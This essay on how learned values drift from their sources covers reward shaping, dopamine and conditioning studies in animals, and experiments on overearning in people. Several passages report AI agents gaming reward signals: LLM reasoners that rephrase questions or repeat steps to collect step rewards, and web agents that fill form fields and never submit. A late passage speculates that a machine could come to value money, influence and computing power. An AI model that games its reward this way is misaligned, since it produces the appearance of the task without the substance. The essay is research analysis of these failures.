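Designers had met a version of this problem long before. A learner rewarded only for reaching a goal may never find the reward, so designers add bonuses for steps along the way, a practice called shaping. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a soccer robot that gets a bonus for touching the ball. The robot may vibrate against the ball continually and never try to score.

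In the best-known case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward whenever it headed towards the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm report that it circled the starting point, though Marklund and colleagues describe it as circling the goal.

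Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back nets 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever gets more total reward than one that reaches the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, going forward and back nets −2, the same as with no bonus.

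Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general rule. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds this bonus to each step:

bonus = discount factor × potential of the new state − potential of the old state

The best policies with the bonus are the same as the best policies without it, whatever potentials the designer picks. This is because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Over a long run, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent's actions can't affect. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

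In the three-state example, we can use the values 0, 97 and 99 as potentials, with no discount. The agent then gets a bonus of 97 for entering the middle state and 2 for moving on to the goal, and loses 99 when it returns to the common state. Staying in the middle state brings no bonus, so it still averages −1, while moving on still averages 0.97. The same values trapped the agent when they were a reward for being in a state, but they do no harm as a reward for changing state. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying would also bring a penalty of 0.97 per step, which gradually cancels the bonus for arriving.

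So rewarding progress is safe only if the agent loses reward for going backwards. The bicycle agent was, in a sense, rewarded for progress, but it kept those rewards when it turned round.

The same distinction matters when training language models to reason. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, found that when they rewarded each step of a solution by how likely a strong solver was to finish correctly from there, the models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong solver can succeed from a rephrased question as easily as from the original, so rephrasing earned a high reward. Rewarding both the final answer and each step's change in the chance of success made models over 6% more accurate than rewarding the final answer alone, and they needed five to six times less data to learn. If the solver can succeed from anywhere, though, its chance of success never changes,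 so rewarding the change teaches the model nothing.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models repeated unnecessary steps to collect more step rewards, and that rewarding the difference between neighbouring steps' rewards partly fixed this. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that adding up step rewards produced models that thought at length but solved few problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes web agents, rewarded for each step, that keep filling in form fields and never press submit.

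A reward for progress can also go wrong if the progress has to be estimated. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, suppose that people judge each step by its advantage, meaning how far it falls short of the best step available. An exact advantage function is safe to use as a reward function, because it equals the true reward plus a potential-based bonus. A learned one contains errors that may not cancel around a loop. If some loop has a positive total reward, an agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards will go round it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to end the task, even if it should carry on.

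Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. In 75 of them, an agent that added up the learned advantages performed differently from one that always took the step with the highest learned advantage, and 73 of those differences were in the direction expected from the loops. They recommend the simpler method of always taking the highest-advantage step. This method never adds up errors, so a loop can't build up a large score.

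### From reward functions to a critic's values

These theorems are all about reward functions. In drift, the critic's learned values can change while the reward function stays correct, and this makes two differences.

Experience can correct a mistaken value but never a mistaken reward. If a proxy gives a reward of 5 in the middle state, the agent receives 5 every time it is there. If the reward function is right but the critic wrongly gives the middle state a value of 105, above the goal's 99, the agent also stays at first. But it receives a reward of −1 at each step, when it expected an average of 0.97. At a learning rate of 0.1, and with the expected average held fixed, the value estimate falls by about 0.2 per step. After about thirty steps it is below 99, and the agent leaves.

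Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that giving a learner a potential-based bonus throughout training is equivalent to adding the same potentials to its initial values. If one learner gets the bonus, another gets the adjusted initial values, and both have the same experiences, they make identical updates. Under nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions, they are also equally likely to take each action next. So a critic that starts out overrating money is in the same position as a learner with such a bonus. It may waste time exploring the wrong things, but the best policy stays the same.

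Wiewiora's proof covers only learners that store a separate value for each action in each state and update it from the rewards they receive. When the brain in Byrnes's model defers to its own guess, an inflated valence sustains itself, much as the agent with the faulty proxy keeps getting its 5. The learned value then works like a reward, so the theorem's protection no longer applies.

The other difference is in how a planner uses its values. A standard planner adds up the rewards it expects along the way and counts value once, for the state where the plan ends. From the middle state, moving on leads to 99 and staying leads to 97, so it moves on. A different planner might add up the values of all the states in the plan. It would score ten moments in the middle state at about 970, and moving on to the goal and then waiting in the common state at just under 200 for the same ten moments. This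 planner stays put, although its critic is exactly right about every state, because it treats value as reward. Marklund and colleagues' proof is about the same mistake.

A planner that works on valence could resemble either one. Byrnes describes valence as a mixture of reward and value. Mixing the two is harmless when the planner compares whole plans by where they lead, although it sounds like the formula for conflation. In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, the valence of a plan or an imagined future amounts to a judgement of how good it is, but Byrnes doesn't think the valence of a concept is such a judgement. A person may like a concept without having judged that more of it would be better.

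A plan's guessed valence is roughly the sum of its concepts' valences, weighted by attention. Suppose flourishing has a valence of 1, a to-do list 0.8 and dull work 0. A plan to go on tidying the list, with full attention on the list, scores 0.8. A plan to do a long, dull job that will make people flourish scores only 0.1 if nine tenths of the attention goes to the work, but 0.9 if nine tenths goes to the result, which is enough to beat tidying the list. The concepts' valences are the same in both cases, so the planner's choice depends on whether it keeps the result in mind.

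This kind of planner is closest to the harmful case when the means is always available, the anchor comes rarely, and the planner credits a plan for including the means, whatever the plan leads to. A to-do list is always available, since a machine can tidy one at any hour. The planner is closest to the harmless case when it follows each plan through to its result and gives that result most of the weight, so that tidying the list earns credit only for bringing flourishing nearer. Even then, the planner needs real outcomes to keep the valence of the imagined results accurate.

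## Conditioning experiments with animals

Animals can't report what they value, so psychologists study what they will work for. Since Pavlov, psychologists have used tones, lights, levers and food to study how value moves from a reward to whatever predicts it. Their experiments help answer two questions about drift: which things gain value, and whether those things keep their value once the reward is gone or the animal no longer wants it.

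### From the reward to the cue

As a monkey learns that a tone means juice, its dopamine neurons start responding to the tone instead of the juice. Tripp and Wickens (2024), in *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, explain how this shift would help an animal learn. Dopamine strengthens connections between neurons only if it arrives within a few seconds, and food often comes later than that. A cue that reliably precedes the food can trigger the dopamine in time.

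A monkey's burst of dopamine at the tone may show only that it expects juice, not that it wants the tone. To tell these apart, experimenters test whether the tone is a conditioned reinforcer, meaning that the animal will work to get the tone when no juice is on offer.

### Expecting food and wanting the cue

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum ran this test on 37 rats in *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017). In their first experiment, 22 rats heard a click followed by a tone 12 times, and white noise followed by a siren 12 times, all without food (the sounds swapped roles for some rats). Over the next four days, two sugar pellets followed the tone 12 times a day, while nothing followed the siren. A rat could now work out that the click leads to the tone and the tone leads to food, although nothing valuable had ever followed the click. Psychologists call this arrangement sensory preconditioning.

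The researchers then took away the food cup and gave the rats two levers. One played the click for two seconds and the other played the white noise for two seconds. The rats pressed both levers rarely, and about equally. When the levers played the tone and the siren instead, the rats pressed more for the tone. Finally, the researchers put the food cup back and played the sounds without food. The rats spent more time in the cup during the click than during the white noise, so they had learned that the click meant food, even though they hadn't pressed more to hear it than to hear the white noise.

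The other 15 rats had the same training in the opposite order. They first learned that the tone meant food, then heard the click before the tone. This is second-order conditioning, as with the dog that salivates at a click before a bell. These rats did press for the click, about as much as for the tone.

| Order of training | Goes to the food cup at the click | Works to hear the click |
|---|---|---|
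| Click before tone, then tone before food | Yes | No |
| Tone before food, then click before tone | Yes | Yes |

TD learning predicts the right-hand column. When the click is followed by a tone that has no value yet, the tone produces no prediction error, so the click gains no value. The tone gains value later, but the click is absent then and still gains none. If the tone already has value when the click is played before it, some of that value passes back to the click.

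Association alone did not spread value in these rats. The click had to lead to something that was valuable at the time. By the same logic, a machine that learned how money works before it valued anything would learn what money is good for without coming to value money itself. It would come to value money later, when it used money to get something it valued, or perhaps when it thought about doing so.

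A rat could in principle rehearse the sounds in its head. If it had recalled the click and then the tone once the tone was valuable, TD learning along that train of thought would have given the click some value. Other researchers had proposed this kind of rehearsal, and Sharpe and colleagues count their result against it. The result doesn't support Byrnes's idea that value spreads between thoughts, but it isn't strong evidence against the idea either. The rats had heard each pair of sounds only 12 times, and nobody knows how often they recalled the click in their cages. Two seconds of sound may also be too short to make a rat recall the whole sequence.

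### Whether dopamine carries the error

Stimulating dopamine neurons makes rats learn about a cue they would otherwise ignore. Silencing the neurons can have the opposite effect. Nasser and colleagues describe an experiment in which two cues together were followed by exactly the food that rats expected, but the researchers briefly silenced the rats' dopamine neurons as the food arrived. The rats later responded less to both cues, as if the food had been disappointing.

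Both experiments measured how strongly a cue made rats look for food. But a rat can look for food in response to a cue it doesn't value, as the click shows, so neither experiment settles whether dopamine had changed the cue's value or the rat's expectations.

Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, used the lever test to check whether a burst of dopamine is a TD error. They made rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light and switched them on for one second as one cue gave way to the next. If the burst is a TD error, the earlier cue should gain value. In the first of three experiments, stimulation helped eight rats learn that one sound led to another, but they pressed no more for the earlier sound than untreated rats did. In the third, six rats had 280 of these bursts while learning a puzzle in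 which a light reversed the meaning of two sounds. They solved the puzzle faster than the control rats did but pressed no more for the light than those rats.

The stimulation worked, since rats from the study would press a lever to switch on their own dopamine neurons. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that in these tasks dopamine taught the rats which event follows which, and added no value to the events. But comparing six rats with six others could easily miss a modest effect, and the paper cites an experiment by other researchers in which a cue became a conditioned reinforcer after being paired directly with dopamine stimulation many times, with no other event nearby. The strength of the stimulation may matter too. According to *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, how a rat's brain represents the stimulation depends on the stimulation's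 frequency.

Neuroscientists still disagree about how well reward prediction errors explain dopamine signals. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls the resemblance between the two one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But even in the original monkey recordings, only 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons behaved this way. The match is good in tasks that a simple TD learner could solve and worse in others. For example, some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another that is equally good. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to either greatly improve the TD account or abandon it.

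Recent papers both support and challenge the TD account. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) defends it and proposes that fixed wiring in the brain compares the value of one moment with the value of the next. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. Total learning over a fixed period was therefore the same whether the mice had many cue–reward pairings or few. A rival model, in which animals look back from a reward to what might have caused it, explains this result. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) describes a model of this type in which dopamine signals that one event caused another, rather than signaling a prediction error.

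A TD learner's values shift a little each time its thoughts move from the anchor to a to-do list and back, so ten times as many passes in the same period would make them drift much further. Under the rival model, where learning depends on elapsed time, the extra passes would add no drift. This is an extrapolation from mice learning about real rewards and punishments, and no one has done the experiment with thoughts.

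The lever test results hold however this dispute about dopamine is resolved. Rats press the lever for some cues and not for others, depending on the order of training.

### Cues that outlast their source

Second-order conditioning provides evidence that value can outlast its source. In 1972 Rizley and Rescorla taught rats that one cue came before an electric shock, and then that a second cue came before the first. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* (Seitz, Blaisdell and Sharpe, 2021) illustrates this design with a tone that predicts the outcome and a light that predicts the tone. Rizley and Rescorla then presented the first cue repeatedly without the shock, a procedure called extinction. The rats grew less afraid of the first cue but remained just as afraid of the second.

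Holland and Rescorla got a similar result with food in 1975. After training, they made the rats stop wanting the food. The rats then responded less to the tone, but just as much to the light. This is like a worker who loses interest in a meal and cares less about the money that buys it, but is as keen as ever on the job that earns the money.

Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* that the light becomes linked to a motivational state, such as fear or the anticipation of eating. Devaluing the tone or the food didn't weaken the response to the light, so the light doesn't seem to work by reminding the rat of either one. The same treatments do weaken the response to a cue in sensory preconditioning, where the cue works as a reminder.

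A TD learner would also keep responding to the light. It lowers the light's value only when the light is followed by a tone that is now worth less, and the experimenters tested the rats before that could happen. So these experiments show that the light's value was out of date, but not that it would have lasted through further experience.

TD learning has more trouble explaining the response to the tone. After the food was spoiled, a pure TD learner would keep valuing the tone until it heard the tone again and got a worse outcome than it predicted. The rats responded less to the tone straight away, so it must have made them think of the food and how they now felt about it. Animals seem to store a value for a cue and also look ahead to what the cue leads to, and the two can give different results.

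Long training may make animals less likely to look ahead to the reward. Seitz and colleagues describe experiments by Holland in which rats heard a tone before getting food. After only a few pairings, making the rats ill after the tone also put them off the food, as though the tone had brought the food to mind. After many pairings, the same treatment no longer put them off the food, though they still responded to the tone.

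### Working for a cue when the food is unwanted

Conditioned reinforcers can also keep their value after the reward is devalued when they are only one step from it. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) relies on an experiment reported in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005). Rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then gave them sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Afterwards, the rats still learned to press a lever that produced only the cue.

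The cue therefore kept one kind of influence while losing another:

| What the rat does | After the food becomes unwanted |
|---|---|
| Goes for food at a cue that came before food | Usually does so less |
| Goes for food at a preconditioned cue | Does so less |
| Goes for food at a second-order cue | Carries on |
| Works for a cue that came before food | Carries on |
| Works for a second-order cue | Not tested, according to Rigoli |

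The evidence for preconditioned cues is weaker than the table suggests. *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex* (2020) found an effect of devaluation only on the first two trials, and every rat soon stopped responding after that.

Rigoli takes the lever pressing to show that the cue has become an end and is no longer just a means to sugar. He says that it has entered the "reward function", by which he means the scores a planner gives to outcomes, including learned scores. That is broader than a reward signal built in by evolution. The rat's hypothalamus presumably gives the cue no reward, and an outdated estimate of value would explain the lever pressing just as well. If the cue is an end, it should go on attracting the rat, whereas an outdated estimate should fall as the rat keeps pressing and nothing good follows.

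There is some evidence that the brain keeps these two influences apart. Rigoli describes experiments in which damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, interfered with rats' working for a cue when they did so for the food it predicted, but not when the cue had value of its own.

Actions can persist in a similar way. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* (2020), rats that could choose between cocaine and sweet saccharin mostly chose saccharin. Researchers then made the rats ill after they drank saccharin, and their intake dropped from about 27 millilitres to 4. When the levers stopped delivering anything, these rats still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, mainly in the first minute.

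### When the value does fall

Rats usually correct themselves once they experience the consequences. Rigoli describes a study by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of them eat their fill. While the lever produced nothing, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When it began to produce food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had never eaten that food on a full stomach, so they had to try it to learn it wasn't worth pressing for.

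Conditioned reinforcers also lose their value if no reward ever comes with them, much as money did in the calculation for a severed link. The animal gradually stops working for the cue. A second-order cue can even come to predict the opposite of what it first predicted. Gostolupce and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats received a second-order cue together with a cue for shock, but no shock. After a hundred of these pairings, the second-order cue had become a signal that no shock was coming.

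A critic that adds up the values of features can produce the same reversal with food. If food still follows a light that appears alone, but not a light and tone together, the light is worth 1 and the tone must be worth −1 for their total to be 0. A means that keeps appearing when the anchor doesn't arrive could become aversive in this way, so spreading value doesn't always make means more attractive.

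The fading may not be permanent. An extinguished response to a cue often returns when the animal meets the cue in a different box, or after some time has passed. Rigoli notes that nobody has established whether conditioned reinforcers return in the same way. If they do, a machine that had learned in one setting to stop pursuing useless money might start again in another.

The arrangement of the cues also affects whether second-order responses survive extinction. They weaken if the two cues appeared at the same time or were of the same kind. For example, pigeons that had learned to peck at a blue light because it came before a white one pecked less at the blue light after the white one stopped predicting a reward. Gostolupce and colleagues suggest that cues presented together may form a single unit or call each other to mind. Correlates often appear at the same time as the anchor, whereas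 means tend to come first. If the pattern holds for concepts, the damp grass would lose its value when the moon did, and the means would be more likely to keep a value of their own.

*Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* reports that extinguishing the first cue weakened people's responses to the second in some studies but not in others.

### Tokens and coins

Tokens are more like money than tones are, because an animal can collect them and must exchange them for rewards. In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that gave them grapes. They then learned to lift a weighted lever for chips alone. They also learned to tell chips that bought grapes from brass ones that bought nothing, and preferred the ones that worked, so to this extent their values followed the reward.

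The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that money would be an especially powerful reinforcer because it goes with many different rewards, such as food and drink. Rigoli finds at best modest experimental support for this. He proposes instead that a token's power depends on how many settings it works in, so money would be a stronger reinforcer for someone who can spend it in several markets than for someone who can spend it in only one. Researchers have yet to test this systematically.

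The best-known case of an animal that wouldn't give up coins it had to exchange for food comes from Keller and Marian Breland, who used Skinner's methods to train animals for shows and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box to get food. It was slow to let go of a single coin, and when it had two, it spent minutes rubbing them together, dipping them into the box and pulling them out again. The rubbing earned nothing and got worse over time. Pigs trained to carry wooden coins to a piggy bank began to drop them on the way and root at them with their snouts, until they were so slow that they didn't earn enough food for the day. Making the pigs hungrier only strengthened the habit.

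The Brelands attributed this behavior to instinct. Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs. Because the coin predicted food, the animal began to treat it as food, and its feeding instincts took over from what it had learned. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". It differs from a drift in values, which would mean that the raccoon had come to love coins more than food.

Instinct explains the raccoon's behavior better than TD learning does. If a meal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, dropping the coin at once is worth 1, while rubbing it for ten steps first is worth only 0.35. A TD learner with ordinary rewards would therefore rub less as it learned, but the raccoon rubbed more, so something other than the coin's learned value must have kept it rubbing.

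Handling food-like objects may itself be rewarding for a raccoon. If so, its estimates would be accurate, and its behavior would no more be a case of drift than that of a miser who enjoys being admired. Either way, a machine would behave like the raccoon only if its programmers had given it a comparable drive, which they might do. For instance, a drive that responds to signs of human happiness might also respond to things that merely predict that happiness.

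### Rats that go to the lever

A milder form of the raccoon's behaviour is common in rats. In the usual experiment, a lever slides into the cage for several seconds, then slides out, and food drops into a cup. The food comes whatever the rat does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the cup and wait. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and touch it.

Shelly Flagel and colleagues reported in 2011 that the two kinds of rat learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but that the dopamine response shifted from the food to the lever only in sign-trackers. A drug that blocks dopamine disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking. This suggests that dopamine helps to make a cue attractive, which is hard to reconcile with the stimulation experiments in which it gave cues no value. The experiments differ in many ways, including how they measured a cue's attraction,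 so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

Sign-tracking also varies with breeding. Tripp and Wickens describe a strain of rat, originally bred for high blood pressure, that develops a weaker tendency to approach cues for reward. They suspect that its dopamine response shifts less fully from the reward to the cue. If so, how much value passes to predictors depends partly on how a brain is built, and designers of brain-like AI might be able to adjust it.

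A rat loses almost nothing by approaching the lever, since the food comes anyway. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (Nasser, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested whether sign-trackers are also slower to give up on unwanted food. The researchers taught 60 rats that a light meant food pellets, made half of them ill after they ate the pellets, then showed all the rats the light again. They used a lever to find out which rats were sign-trackers only after this test. The sign-trackers were the ones that had kept going to the food cup when the light came on, even though the pellets had made them sick.

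The researchers had also expected sign-trackers to show stronger second-order conditioning, but in a separate experiment with 24 rats, the sign-trackers did not. So sign-trackers may not pass more value from cue to cue than other rats do, and they may have trouble updating that value.

Even this inflexibility can fade with more training. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, sign-trackers with limited training went to the lever as much as before once they had eaten their fill of the food, but those with extended training went less. Learned actions usually change in the opposite direction, becoming less sensitive to devaluation the longer an animal trains. This difference makes it harder to predict whether a machine's attachment to a means would become more fixed over time.

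### From tones to concepts

The rats in these experiments are hungry, hear sounds that last ten seconds, and take a test that lasts about half an hour. An AI that valued human flourishing would be dealing, over years, with a concept that has no particular sound or shape. The experiments can show that real brains have a learning rule of this general type, and that the value an animal stores for a cue can be lower or higher than its knowledge of the outcome would justify. The rats with the preconditioned click knew that it led to food but didn't want the click, while the rats in Parkinson's experiment wanted a cue that led to food they no longer liked.

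Conditioning experiments with animals can't show whether the gap between the value of a predictor or means and the value of its outcome would close in a creature able to notice it. A person might come to value worthless money less by thinking about what it can buy, but nobody knows how to get a rat to do this.

Most devaluation experiments make the food unappealing and then test whether the cue for it keeps its value. The case that matters for drift is different, because the AI still values flourishing but money no longer helps bring it about. The closest match in animals is a token that can no longer be exchanged for food while the animal is still hungry, and animals do eventually stop working for such tokens. But a rat can tell that no food has come, and an AI may have no equally direct way to detect whether flourishing has resulted.

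It is also unknown whether abstract concepts can become conditioned reinforcers. Rigoli suggests that they might through generalisation. Someone who has come to like attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents may infer that they care about respecting tradition, and then pursue tradition in situations unrelated to how the liking began. He stresses that this is speculation. If it is right, a machine that had come to like money, influence and computing power might come to like power in general, and that would be harder to correct by showing that any one of the three was no longer useful.

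Rigoli also suggests why animals would evolve to treat predictors as worth having. Planning every action through to its final reward takes too much computation, and pursuing things that usually lead to reward takes less. A reflective planner could check these shortcuts more often than a rat can. In Byrnes's model, though, the planner chooses which thoughts to pursue by their valence, so it would check whether money still served the anchor only if the thought of checking appealed to it.

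## Studies of money and association in people

It is easier to find out whether a means has become an end for a person than for a rat, because people can say what they want money for and understand at once when told that a token has become worthless. Long before anyone tested the idea, philosophers and psychologists said that means become ends.

### Mill's pebbles and Allport's sailor

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that happiness is the only thing people desire for its own sake, so he had to explain why some people seem to desire virtue for its own sake too. He answered that virtue begins as a means to happiness and becomes a part of it. He illustrated this with money, which is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but which people come to want for itself because they associate it with what it buys. He added that the desire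 for money can keep growing while the desires for the things it buys are fading.

That last remark can be tested. Mill predicts that some people will want less of what money buys without wanting less money, which shouldn't happen if money is only a means.

The philosopher G. E. Moore replied in *Hedonism* (1903), a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that Mill had contradicted himself. If people desire money in and for itself, then happiness isn't the only thing they desire for its own sake, and calling money a "part of happiness" doesn't resolve the contradiction if happiness means pleasure. Moore's objection also matters for drift, because Mill's phrase covers both the miser who gets reward from having money and the miser whose love of money no longer depends on reward.

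Gordon Allport, an American psychologist of personality, argued more generally in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then sustain themselves. For example, a man who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea years later, when he is a rich banker and no longer needs a sailor's wage. On this view, the link to the original motive is only historical, so removing that motive should leave the later one just as strong.

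Allport supported this with everyday examples and a few experiments. In one experiment, rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after also learning a short one. In another, an experimenter irritated rats' ears. A month later the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation. Allport also cited industrial research in which workers sped up for a special incentive and kept up the pace after it ended.

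Many of Allport's human examples have a simpler explanation. The banker may just enjoy the sea, and a musician who first practised to silence critics may have found that playing is a pleasure. If so, the first motive led each of them to something rewarding, which they now value correctly. Allport's miser, and his businessman who works himself into ill health and even back into poverty, are harder to explain this way, but he offers no measurements of either.

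William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to instincts, had objected that if means turn into ends, then walking and dressing should become passions after enough practice. Allport accepted a limit in reply, which was that a skill drives behaviour only while it is incomplete. Toddlers walk for the sake of walking, but once they have mastered it they walk to get somewhere. Art, science and love keep motivating people because nobody ever finishes them. This suggests that a means is most likely to become an end if it can never be completed. Money would be a strong candidate, since there is always more to earn.

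### Working for points

Christopher Hsee and several colleagues studied a version of the question in the laboratory. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee, 2003) defines a medium as a token that people receive as the immediate reward for effort. The token has no value of its own, but people can trade it for something they want.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* describes one of the experiments. Some students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio, which is generally less popular. About three quarters chose the shorter job. Other students had the same two jobs, but the shorter one paid 60 points and the longer one 100. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla and needed 100 for pistachio. More than half of these students chose the longer job and took the pistachio.

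The points could only be exchanged for the same two ice creams, yet they changed what many students chose. This doesn't necessarily mean that students wanted points. Some may have cared only about the ice cream and wrongly assumed that one requiring 100 points must be better than one requiring 60.

The points were also new to the students, who hadn't yet exchanged any for ice cream, so temporal-difference learning within the experiment couldn't have given the points value. If the students found the points attractive, it was probably because of a lifetime of marks, scores and wages in which more was better. A critic that adds up the values of features could make this mistake, because "a higher number" would already have some value when the points were first introduced.

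Hsee and colleagues attribute their results to three illusions. The ice cream experiment illustrates the first, in which the medium makes a poor option look advantageous. In the second, the medium makes an uncertain option look certain, as when a job is sure to earn points that may not bring a prize. In the third, it makes diminishing returns look constant. If each extra hour of work improves the prize by less than the hour before but always earns ten points, a worker who watches the points has no reason to slow down and would work longer than one who watches the prize.

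All three are mistakes about which option is better. The students still handed over their points for ice cream, as people would if they saw the points as a means. The experiment shows that a means can lead people to choose an option that serves their end less well, even if they don't value the means as an end. It doesn't show whether the same students would choose the longer job again after eating the pistachio, so it provides little evidence about whether the effect lasts.

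### More chocolate than anyone could eat

*Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people keep earning after they have enough. This is hard to establish in ordinary life, because someone who goes on working may be saving for retirement, emergencies or their children. The researchers designed a task that removed those reasons.

Bownds (2013), a blogger on psychology, quotes the researchers' description of the procedure. Each person sat alone at a computer with a headset for two five-minute phases. In the first phase they could relax and listen to music, or press a key that interrupted it with a noise. Enough presses earned a chocolate, and the computer displayed the running total. They could eat the chocolates only in the second phase. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), the music was pleasant piano music from a video game and the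 noise resembled someone sawing wood. Everyone knew from the start that they couldn't take leftovers home.

| | High earners | Low earners |
|---|---|---|
| Presses needed for one chocolate | 20 | 120 |
| Chocolates earned, on average | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| Presses this implies | about 215 | about 300 |

The high earners ate only 4.3 of the chocolates they had earned and left about 60%. They had predicted their appetites fairly well, since HuffPost reports that they expected to eat 3.75. The low earners earned fewer chocolates than they expected to be able to eat.

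Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they are tired instead of until they have enough. The number of presses supports this interpretation. High earners got six times as much chocolate per press, but the two groups did broadly similar amounts of work. If people had been pressing to get a bigger pile, high earners would have had more reason to press. The size of the pile seems to have had little influence on whether people kept pressing or stopped.

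Leftover chocolate did people no harm beyond the noise they had endured to earn it, so in another experiment the researchers made earning too much unpleasant. Participants earned jokes and had to sit through all of them in three minutes. The best number was about 6.6, or roughly 27 seconds per joke. Half the participants had to think beforehand about how many jokes they wanted to earn. They earned 6.9 on average and reported being happier at the end than the others, who earned 11.3, or about 16 seconds per joke.

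Asking one question therefore removed nearly all the excess earning. The high earners in the chocolate experiment had also forecast how much they would eat, but they overearned anyway. Knowing one's limit may not be enough unless one also makes it a target for the work. This fits Allport's idea that a motive subsides when its task is complete, because a target gives an otherwise endless task an end.

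Preventing participants from earning too much also made them happier. Someone who had come to love earning for its own sake should have resented the limit at least a little.

In Aubrey Daniels' *Overearning?*, a post on a consultancy's blog, Andy Lattal, a psychologist who studies reinforcement, complains that the experimenters never worked out what was reinforcing the key presses. He suggests that accumulating might itself be reinforcing, or that persistence might be. In his view, the experimenters found only that college students earned more chocolates than they ate. If accumulating was reinforcing, the growing total had become a conditioned reinforcer, which would make the result more relevant to drift. But people put in similar effort at very different rates of pay, which counts against this without ruling it out. Boredom may also have played a part, because they had little else to do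 for five minutes. It can't be the whole explanation, since people who had thought about how many jokes they wanted stopped sooner, in the same room with the same music.

Zeelenberg, Seuntjens and colleagues (2020), in *When enough is not enough*, also found overearning in a laboratory study of 153 people, and found more of it in those who scored high on a greed questionnaire. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that greedy people mind the work no less than others do, but think the pursuit of wealth more important. That is closer to Mill's miser than anything in the original experiments, although a person can think wealth important because of what it buys.

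Zeelenberg and colleagues also tested 185 people and brought 133 of them back to do the task again. According to the abstract of *When enough is not enough*, people overearned less the second time but didn't stop, and greedy people still overearned more. A learner that is disappointed by useless earnings would improve in this way. It would be useful to know whether more sessions would have removed the remaining overearning.

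In *Mind over money* (2026), people who had seen reminders of money overearned more than people who hadn't, and eight minutes of guided meditation made people less sensitive to the reminders. Perhaps thinking of money triggers a habit of earning. Psychologists have had trouble replicating several older experiments in which reminders of money changed behaviour, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

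### Money as a tool and money as a drug

People handle money daily for decades, unlike the chocolates used in laboratory studies. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, ask what biological basis the desire for money could have, given that no other species seems to share it. They describe two ways something with no biological use could become a strong motivator.

Lea and Webley discuss two theories of why people want money. The tool theory is that people want it because they can exchange it for food, shelter and other things that matter to them biologically. The drug theory compares money to nicotine, which acts on the nervous system much as natural rewards do but without providing the benefits for which those rewards evolved. Money might similarly trigger human instincts without satisfying their purpose. Lea and Webley suggest an instinct for trading, which they derive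 from the exchange of favours, and another for playing with objects. They think the drug theory is needed to supplement the tool theory, which can't explain everything people do with money.

The journal printed replies alongside the article. Ainslie (2006), in *What good are facts?*, agrees that money has an emotional value beyond the goods it can buy, but doesn't think this requires a special instinct. He treats money as one example of how people value anything that isn't useful to them. Sanabria (2006), in *Tools, drugs, and signals in the road from evolution to money*, argues that conditioning is a clearer and better-supported explanation than a direct appeal to instinctual drives.

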